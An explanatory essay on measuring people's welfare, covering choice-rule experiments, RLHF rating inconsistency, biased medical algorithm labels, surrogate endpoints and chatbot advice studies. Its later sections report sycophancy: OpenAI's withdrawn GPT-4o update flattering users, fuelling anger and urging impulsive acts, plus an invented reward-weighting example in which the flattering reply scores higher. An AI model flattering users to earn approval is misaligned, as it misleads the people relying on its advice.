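1. Participants looked at general rules for choosing between gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make the choice themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay.
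2. They chose between gambles that often lead people to break those rules.
3. The researchers showed them each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

One rule was that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. Suppose a participant can pick one of three gambles. Black has a 20% chance of $10, white a 20% chance of $7, and grey a 40% chance of $6. She picks black, but when white is removed, she picks grey. White is clearly worse than black, and its presence may have made black look good.

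Participants wanted the rules to choose for them about 85% of the time, but those who endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. The table shows how they dealt with conflicts between their choices and the rules they endorsed. Its percentages leave out a few cases where people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.

| Rule | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
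|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option shouldn't matter | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing the same third gamble into both options shouldn't matter | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose a gamble that gives better chances at every prize level | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |

People might change their choices just because a screen shows them a rule. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about one participant in ten endorsed a typical opposite rule. When these participants resolved a conflict between the rule and their choices, they favoured the rule 36% of the time, compared with 79% for the sensible rules. So some people will follow any rule they have endorsed, but this doesn't explain most of the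 corrections.

The evidence is weaker for the more complicated rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment online with 500 people, using only the rule about mixing in a third gamble. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite just as often. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and repeated the test of the rule about unchosen options with 451 people. They conclude that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, the first two in the table. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of harder rules even when somebody points them out. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes another possibility, that people consider their violations rational and keep them on purpose.

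This method lets the participant decide whether the rule or the choice was wrong, but the researchers still assume that her last decision is her best one. They argue that she has strictly more information by then. People also left more conflicts unresolved towards the end, a sign of fatigue, though in the main experiment the difference could be due to chance. A feed could similarly let a user set a rule, such as no videos after midnight, and later show her the nights she broke it. If she changed the rule, the platform would have little reason to treat those nights as mistakes.

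### Describing the same option more plainly

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, define mistakes more narrowly, as misunderstandings of what an option leads to. They asked people what amount of money today they would value as much as a future payment, and described each payment in two ways. For example, the complex description of one payment was $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day, compounded daily, and the plain one was $20 in 36 days, roughly what the investment pays. Participants weren't told that the two were equivalent.

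Suppose a woman values the investment at $14 today and the plain promise at $17. Her misunderstanding can then cost her up to

$$|v_{\text{plain}} - v_{\text{complex}}| = |17 - 14| = \$3$$

If somebody offers her $15 today instead of the investment, she will accept, although she values the same payoff at $17 when it is described plainly. A more impatient person might value $20 in 36 days at only $10. If she understands compound interest, she will also value the investment at $10, and the researchers will record no mistake. They therefore don't have to decide how patient people should be, but they do have to assume that the plain description conveys everything people care about, much as the canteen manager had to assume that ordering a day ahead removed temptation.

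Ambuehl and colleagues used this measure to evaluate lessons on compound interest in two experiments, with 504 and 401 people. A video lesson alone didn't bring the two valuations closer together on average, but a version with practice questions and feedback did. The video alone still raised both test scores and the value people put on investments, and either result could be mistaken for success because people tend to underestimate compound growth.

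Further versions of the video showed why. One kept the rhetoric, including a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe, but removed most of the substance. It made people value investments more but barely improved their test scores. Another kept the substance but removed the rhetoric, and it had roughly the opposite effect. The full video had raised valuations generally, including among people who already valued the investments too highly. A feed that pushes everyone towards worthier articles could likewise be wrong for users who already read plenty of them.

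### What a fully informed person would want

These methods all treat some of a person's judgements as better guides than others to what is good for her. A common philosophical defence of this is the *full-information account*, which Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed in different forms. It can be set out in four premises.

1. What is good for a person must depend on what she herself cares about.
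2. Her present desires may rest on ignorance or bad reasoning, and satisfying desires of that kind may do her no good.
3. There is a fact about what she would want if she knew everything relevant, imagined it vividly and reasoned without error.
4. Those informed desires have authority over her present ones, because they are what she would want after correcting her own errors.

On full-information theories of welfare, a person's good is what she would want if fully informed. Brandt asks whether a desire would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Railton asks what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which will make him feel worse. If he understood his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

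The ideal ratings in the news experiment fall far short of this standard. When people said what they would ideally read, they had seen only a post about each article, and knew no more than when they said what they actually wanted. Their answers after reading were better informed but mixed, with the ideal system's articles rated more worthwhile but less enjoyable. It is unclear from the account how much a fully informed reader would care about each quality.

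David Sobel challenges the third premise. To compare two very different lives, a person would need to know what each is like to live, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who vividly remembers city life can't experience an Amish village the way a person who has known nothing else does. If she sampled the lives in turn, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is doubtful that she could hold them all in mind and weigh them fairly.

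Connie Rosati's objection also threatens the fourth premise. How someone responds to a fact depends on her personality, so a person able to appreciate every possible life would need traits that the actual person lacks. Such a person might be so different that it is unclear why her desires should determine what is good for the actual person.

Railton's version partly answers Rosati, because the informed self advises the actual person as she is. A shy person's informed self could love parties and still want her to have a quiet evening. But Railton's version doesn't explain how the informed self compares all the possible lives, or why her advice should be authoritative if she has become a very different person. A more modest reply drops the demand for full information. Someone choosing between two articles needs to know what they contain and how they will affect her, but not what it is like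 to be Amish. Her considered choices would then be evidence of what is good for her, but wouldn't define it. Somebody would still have to decide how much information is enough.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that economists who try to remove errors from people's choices assume a rational chooser inside each person, whose preferences would show if biases didn't get in the way. A customer might take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She may know everything about both foods and make no error of logic, because the position of the cake may affect what she feels like eating. If so, she has no hidden preference for better reasoning to uncover. This would undermine Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that system 2 holds a user's real preferences.

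The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct choices without believing in an inner rational chooser. They need only think that people tend to be better judges of what is good for them when they avoid certain errors. The objection applies less to Ambuehl and colleagues' method, because misjudging what an investment pays is an error whether or not anyone has a hidden preference. The method would not help with the cake, because the customer already knows what she is getting.

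Nielsen and Rehbeck's results give each side some support. Most people whose choice changed when an unchosen gamble disappeared went on to correct the inconsistency, so they did reject something about their original choices. But they could satisfy the rule by picking either black both times or grey both times. A participant who settles on grey may have discovered what she already wanted, or she may have made up her mind because the screen showed her a conflict.

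### Ratings without a settled preference

The same doubt applies to the ratings that companies use to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these ratings may not record a preference. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

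They looked for signs of this in two datasets. In one, PRISM, people score responses from language models. They compared 683 pairs of ratings, each pair given by one person to nearly identical material, and in 20% of pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which both the prompt and the response were identical. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, like the ratings of the greeting. Another 14 seemed to reflect opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected only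 inconsistent cases. PRISM also shows people responses from several models side by side, so a greeting could score differently next to better or worse alternatives.

The researchers used the other dataset, PluriHarms, to test whether wording affected people's ratings of how harmful various requests were. They found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 71% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

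Inconsistent raters also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results rather than just adding random noise. However, somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may favour people who call nearly everything harmful. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

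They also accept that a person can have a preference even if her answers vary somewhat. Someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and training on that preference can be reasonable. The problem is greater when her answer depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options.

Khambatta and colleagues could test their ideal ratings in similar ways, by asking the same people again a month later and by replacing "ideally want to read" with "would be glad to have read". If the answers changed a lot, a recommender trained on them would be learning from passing moods or from the wording of the question, and there would be little reason to think its picks match what people want on reflection.

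Stable answers would remove that worry, but they wouldn't show that following them is good for anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency tests also miss people who interpret a question in an unintended way every time. More importantly for welfare, people can consistently prefer something that is bad for them. A user might say every month, however researchers phrase the question, that she would ideally read more tips on picking shares. If she followed the tips and lost her savings, her answers would still pass every test of stability, and researchers would have to look at her finances to discover the harm.

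## Medical algorithms judged by patients' health

Medicine often has direct evidence of whether people were harmed. Hospitals record blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths, and these records can show that a doctor's judgement was wrong or that a patient's preference was bad for their health. Health is only one part of welfare, but hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists would all normally count preventing a heart attack as a gain.

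But much medical data also reflects how patients and doctors behave. Spending on a patient depends partly on whether she goes to the doctor, and a diagnosis depends on what the doctor notices. Models that read X-rays mostly learn from radiologists' opinions, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's opinion of a tissue sample. A medical model can therefore do well in its developers' tests and still be wrong about who is ill.

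### Spending as a measure of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

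The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not her race, to predict the total cost of her care in the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. If a patient scored in the top 45%, the hospital asked her doctor to consider enrolling her.

As a prediction of spending, the score was accurate for both groups. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. In symbols,

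$$E[\text{cost} \mid \text{score, Black}] \approx E[\text{cost} \mid \text{score, White}]$$

$$E[\text{illness} \mid \text{score, Black}] > E[\text{illness} \mid \text{score, White}]$$

Both can be true because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the data had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Trust may matter too. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a Black doctor rather than a White one.

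The error was in using spending as a measure of illness, so testing the model on more spending data could not have revealed it. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs.

In machine learning, a model's *label* is the outcome it learns to predict. To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

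| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it had learned to predict, but was also of some use for finding the others. A developer could have defended any of the three labels, yet the proportion of Black patients in the group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

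The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Human review had raised the share of Black patients in the programme only slightly. Of the patients who entered, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

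Diagnosed chronic conditions are a better label than spending, but they also depend on behaviour, since a patient has to see a clinician to be diagnosed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, so the records may miss more of their illness. If so, the true gap would be even larger. The study also did not show that changing the label made anyone healthier. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. To test that, researchers would have to run a trial that selects patients by the old and new labels and compares their health afterwards.

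### Learning from patients' pain

Obermeyer and Mullainathan also studied a case where the usual label is an expert's opinion. Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, but many people with a mild grade are in severe pain. Black patients report more pain than others with the same grade, and some researchers have concluded that the extra pain must come from outside the knee, for example from stress. But the standard grades, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations, might miss causes of pain inside the knee.

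Slides from the National Academies describe a study in which Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this by training a neural network on patients' pain. The slides note that any hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays matched with the patient's own experience of pain are much harder to find. The researchers found them in a public study of people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained the network on 25,049 X-rays and tested it on 11,320 from 1,295 other patients.

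On a 100-point scale, Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among people with the same radiological grade, a reduction of 9%, and 6.1 points among people with the same score from the network, a reduction of 43%. Something visible in the knee therefore seems to explain a good part of the difference.

Bond and Lang's objection that groups may use a scale differently also applies to pain. But the network's only input is the X-ray, which wouldn't show a habit of choosing worse numbers, so the network could pick up such a habit only by detecting patients' race from the image. To check for this, the researchers confirmed that it also predicted pain among patients of the same race. They also trained a version without any Black patients, so that it couldn't learn to associate being Black with reporting more pain. That version still accounted for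 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiological grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for versions trained on equally large but diverse sets.

The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers don't know which features of the knee it uses. It could still affect treatment, because surgeons are more likely to replace a knee that looks bad on an X-ray. If the network's score replaced the grade, the share of Black patients' knees with both severe pain and a severe X-ray rating would rise from 11% to 22%. The network was trained to predict pain, which is closer to what patients care about than a radiologist's grade. But the study can't show whether surgery would relieve those patients' pain, so the recommendation to operate would still need a trial.

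### Which patients should doctors test for a heart attack?

Health outcomes can also be used to check emergency doctors' decisions. A blocked artery can kill, but its symptoms may resemble acid reflux, and testing for it is expensive and sometimes risky. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) compared doctors' decisions with what later happened to patients, using 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. After 2.9% of visits, doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries. Of the patients they tested, 14.6% later received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery.

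The researchers trained a model on tested patients to predict who would need this treatment, using 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit. They then sorted held-out patients by predicted risk. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved in the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients and $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. About 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common cutoff for cost-effectiveness. The hospital was therefore testing many people who were very unlikely to benefit.

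Doctors also seemed to miss patients who would have benefited from testing. They tested only 38% of patients whose predicted risk matched that of the top fifth of tested patients. The researchers couldn't evaluate these decisions by comparing them with test results alone, because the untested patients had none.

This is the *selective-label problem*. Suppose 200 patients look identical in the hospital's records, but 100 of them are pale and sweating, which nobody writes down. Doctors test those 100 and find blockages in 30. Of the 100 they send home untested, 5 have a blockage.

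| | Patients | Blockages | True risk | Risk according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Untested | 100 | 5 | 5% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients will estimate a 30% risk for people with these records. It will also look well calibrated on held-out data, because those data come from tested patients too. An analyst might then conclude that the doctors missed 30 blockages when they missed 5. Each test result is a medical fact, but the doctors decided which patients to test.

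The real data showed signs of the same problem. Taken literally, the model's predictions implied that testing all the high-risk untested patients in the held-out group would find 2,738 further cases, although doctors had found only 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer gave a new version of the model the patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which doctors see during the visit. The new version predicted a lower risk for all the highest-risk untested patients whose ECGs they had. The doctors had evidently been using information that the original model lacked.

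### Finding out about untested patients

One remedy is to follow the patients doctors didn't test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of blockage in the 30 days after each visit. Overall, 1.1% of untested patients had one of these outcomes, below the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. In the highest-risk of ten groups, 15.6% did.

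The doctors seem to have overlooked some of these patients, rather than recognising the danger and judging them too frail for treatment. Doctors would normally order at least an ECG for anyone they suspected of having a blockage, since it is cheap and harmless. Yet among the highest-risk quarter of patients, those who had neither a test nor an ECG still had an event rate of 4.3%.

The researchers took deaths from national records, but they could see other events only if the patient came back to the same health system, so the true rates of those events may be higher. Even when a patient had a bad outcome, a test might not have prevented it.

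Another remedy is to compare hospital staff who order more tests with those who order fewer. In the invented example, suppose a more cautious shift sees 200 patients, tests 120 of them and finds 31 blockages. The extra 20 tests found 1 blockage, so the risk among patients whom only the more cautious shift would test is about 5%, not 30%. The comparison works if patients arrive without regard to who is on duty, so that the shifts see similar people.

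Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts in this way and found that more testing made no clear difference to patients' health on average. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a reduction of about a third.

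That effect is surprisingly large. On a Monday evening, for example, a high-risk patient had a 19.9% chance of being tested in the tenth of shifts with the most testing and a 16.8% chance in the tenth with the least. If the figure for deaths compares the same shifts, about 3 extra tests per 100 patients prevented between 2 and 3 deaths. That is hard to believe, because the researchers assume that treatment reduces the harm of a blockage by only a quarter. By another calculation in the paper, testing differed more between shifts, which would make the result less extreme. Chance may also have inflated the effect, or staff on shifts with more testing may give heart patients better care in other ways. The researchers reply that generally better care should have helped lower-risk patients too, and they found no such benefit.

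The comparison also gives no information about patients who would not be tested on any shift. Partly for this reason, estimates of how many tests doctors failed to order range from 16% to nearly 100% of the number they did order. Several methods with different weaknesses provide good evidence that doctors missed some high-risk patients, but the scale of the problem is uncertain.

The study also shows what a model fitted only to doctors' behaviour would have learned. Mullainathan and Obermeyer fitted risk models of increasing complexity. The one that best matched doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors weighed the 49 reasonably well but seemed to neglect the rest, and they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

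### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

The researchers needed at most a year of follow-up to see whether emergency patients survived. Many other outcomes take longer to observe, so medical researchers often use a *surrogate*, an early or easy measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

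The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard warning about surrogates. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats, so drugs that suppress these beats seemed likely to save lives. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the trial tested this. Doctors first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs and used a portable monitor to check the surrogate, which was whether the extra beats stopped. The drugs worked by this measure in 1,727 patients, and the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo.

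After an average of ten months, the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because of these results:

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The final count was similar, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The final analysis could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use strategies designed only to suppress such beats.

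### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

In the year of the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate requires. His conditions are usually given as four:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the final outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the final outcome.
4. Once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing whether she had the treatment tells you nothing more about her final outcome.

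The last condition is the demanding one. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the final outcome, it requires

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

In the arrhythmia trial, this condition would mean that two patients with equally few extra beats had the same risk of death, even if only one of them was taking the drug. The drugs met the other three conditions, but the trial's results strongly suggest that they didn't meet this one.

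A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of patients who have few. A drug that moves everyone from the first group to the second seems to save 6 lives in 100. If it also kills 9 in 100 in some other way, the death rate rises to 13%. The drug may not save even those 6, because extra beats might only be a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them would leave the damage as it was.

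Few surrogates satisfy the last condition exactly, so researchers also estimate how close they come. *Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers* (2020) uses the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{effect that remains when both groups have the same surrogate values}}{\text{total effect}}$$

If a drug adds 5 months of life on average, but only 1 month of that gain remains when comparing patients with the same surrogate value, the surrogate explains 80% of the drug's benefit. The surrogate doesn't have to cause the benefit to account for it statistically.

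All these checks need data on the final outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary, so the evidence has to come from earlier trials that measured both. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops a way to use several such trials to check whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome from trial to trial. This is stricter than checking whether the surrogate and the outcome are correlated across patients, a test that extra heartbeats and sudden death would have passed.

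### Combining early results into an index

A single early measurement may miss most of a treatment's effect, but several together might capture it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines them into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs data from an experiment that has measured only the early results, and a second dataset, not necessarily experimental, with both the early results and the long-term outcome. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes the method as keeping the real treatments from the experiment and filling in each missing long-term outcome with the value predicted from the second dataset.

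Suppose a city wants to know whether job training will raise employment over nine years.

1. In older records, people who worked steadily for the first 18 months went on to work 70% of the time over the nine years. Everyone else worked 30% of the time.
2. In the new experiment, 40% of trainees work steadily for the first 18 months, compared with 30% of the control group.
3. The index for trainees is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%. For the control group it is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42%.
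4. The estimated long-term effect is the difference, 4 percentage points.

The estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that the researchers assigned the training fairly, which randomisation ensures. The second is that the early results satisfy Prentice's last condition. Suppose this fails because the training puts people into jobs that soon disappear, so that trainees who work steadily at first end up working only 60% of the time. The true average for all trainees is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%, the same as the control group's, but the index still shows a gain of 4 points.

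The remaining assumption is *comparability*, which means early results must predict the long-term outcome in the same way in both datasets. A World Bank blog post gives the example of a training experiment in Guatemala analysed with social security records from Mexico. A steady first year of work might lead to lasting employment in one country but not the other.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in several parts of California, with nine years of follow-up data. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the nine-year data, which would need about 2.4 times as many participants to give the same precision. The index gives a more precise estimate because it leaves out the variation in later employment that early employment doesn't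 predict. According to the World Bank post, an index built from trainees in Riverside also seemed to work in three other Californian cities.

The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because it used early employment to predict later employment, and all four places were in the same state and ran similar programmes. In *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang use a broader range of evidence from nine long-running trials in development economics. Because those trials eventually measured the long-term outcomes, they show how far off the index would have been in each case. Athey and colleagues also describe how to estimate the bias when an assumption fails and how to check the assumptions as later outcomes become available.

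### Next week's mood and next year's well-being

The social media experiments mostly measured well-being after a few weeks or months, though users presumably also care about the years after that. A platform that wanted to estimate users' well-being a year from now could ask about their mood next week and use the answers as a surrogate. A platform that relies on retention already treats it as a surrogate for well-being, usually without testing that assumption.

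Suppose surveys show that people whose mood is 1 SD higher this week have well-being 0.4 SD higher a year from now. A new feed raises next week's mood by 0.1 SD, so an index based on mood predicts a gain of 0.04 SD next year. But some people are more cheerful by temperament, and they will tend to score high both times. If temperament explains the whole correlation, the feed's effect on mood could vanish within a month, leaving no gain next year. Taking people's earlier mood into account would remove only some of this error, because other lasting advantages, such as a secure job, can also improve both mood and later well-being.

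A feed could also improve people's mood while harming them in ways their mood doesn't yet reflect. Someone who enjoys her evenings online may gradually stop calling her friends, and notice the loss only when she needs them. As with the arrhythmia drugs, the early measurement would look good while the feed caused harm in another way. Measuring sleep and time with friends as well as mood would help, but only with harms the researchers had thought of.

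Averages can mislead even when early mood is never wrong about the direction of anyone's later well-being. In this invented example, a new feed has different effects on two groups of users:

| | Share of users | Mood next week (SD) | Well-being next year (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 80% | +0.1 | 0 |
| Vulnerable users | 20% | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Average | | +0.04 | −0.06 |

The platform would see an improvement after a week and adopt a feed that makes people worse off on average. It could discover the problem by looking at the groups separately, provided it knew in advance who was vulnerable.

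Early mood can still be useful evidence. A feed that makes people miserable within a week has probably failed, unless there is a specific reason to expect later benefits, as there is with giving up smoking. Improved mood is weaker evidence that the feed is good for people. To find out how much weaker, a platform could keep a random group of users on the old feed for a year, measure everyone's mood, sleep and social life after a week, and measure their well-being at the end of the year. After several such trials of different changes, it could check whether the changes that helped most in the first week also helped most after a year.

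## Chatbot ratings, advice followed and later well-being

Chatbot developers often rely on ratings that people give during a conversation, before acting on the chatbot's advice. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to send her sister an angry message. The chatbot calls the message honest and brave, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up, then sends the message. Her rating can't reflect what happens between the sisters afterwards, which partly determines whether sending it was good for her.

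### From a thumbs-up to a new model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT with several *reward signals*, which score responses on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

In an invented example, a user wants to quit her job and live off share trading. A primary signal scores two possible replies for quality, and a second signal predicts how likely she is to give each one a thumbs-up.

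| Reply | Primary signal | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the risks | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Praises her courage | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs-up signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, and a developer could pass that threshold just by giving users more say.

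A thumbs-up expresses an opinion, so it contains more information than a click. But many raters may not have a settled preference, and even those who do can only rate what they know at the time. That knowledge is often enough when a user asks for code she can run straight away, but her rating is much less informative when she asks for advice about her job or her sister.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

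On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the model's everyday behaviour before the release:

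| Evidence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit part of the testing |

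OpenAI released the update because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its early assessment was that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the primary signal limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe retraining the model without the new signal, and the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data.

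The user trial was very unlikely to expose the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it by metrics such as thumbs ratings. This is behavioural validation, and a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings by flattering users would pass.

The episode also isn't direct evidence that users were worse off, because OpenAI withdrew the update after monitoring early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days, without measuring anyone's well-being. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. Sycophancy tests can show how often a chatbot flatters people, but researchers still have to find out how that flattery affects them.

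### Advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured people's well-being before and after they received a chatbot's advice. They recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants answered questionnaires, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and answered the questionnaires again straight afterwards and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the last session.

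The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. Participants in eight groups each discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether GPT-4o's instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific or general advice, and whether GPT-4o received personal information about the participant, such as questionnaire answers. Participants in the ninth group talked about hobbies or interests.

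At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. The figure was 77.7% when GPT-4o had personal information and 73.6% when it didn't. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed GPT-4o's suggestions.

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining answers to 90 questions, on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one score. The table compares changes in this score from its starting level across groups, in units close to a standard deviation. Brackets give 95% intervals.

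| Comparison | Straight after the talk | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice minus hobby talk | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice minus hobby talk | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed advice minus didn't, advice groups | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed advice minus didn't, hobby group | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

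Luettgau and colleagues say that talking about hobbies briefly raised well-being, which could explain the early gap. The first row therefore doesn't show that discussing a problem made people unhappier than they had been. The gap had closed by follow-up. The interval makes it unlikely that advice beat hobby talk by more than 0.04, less than half the gain from leaving Facebook for four weeks. Personalised advice did better than other advice at follow-up, by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08), but no better than hobby talk.

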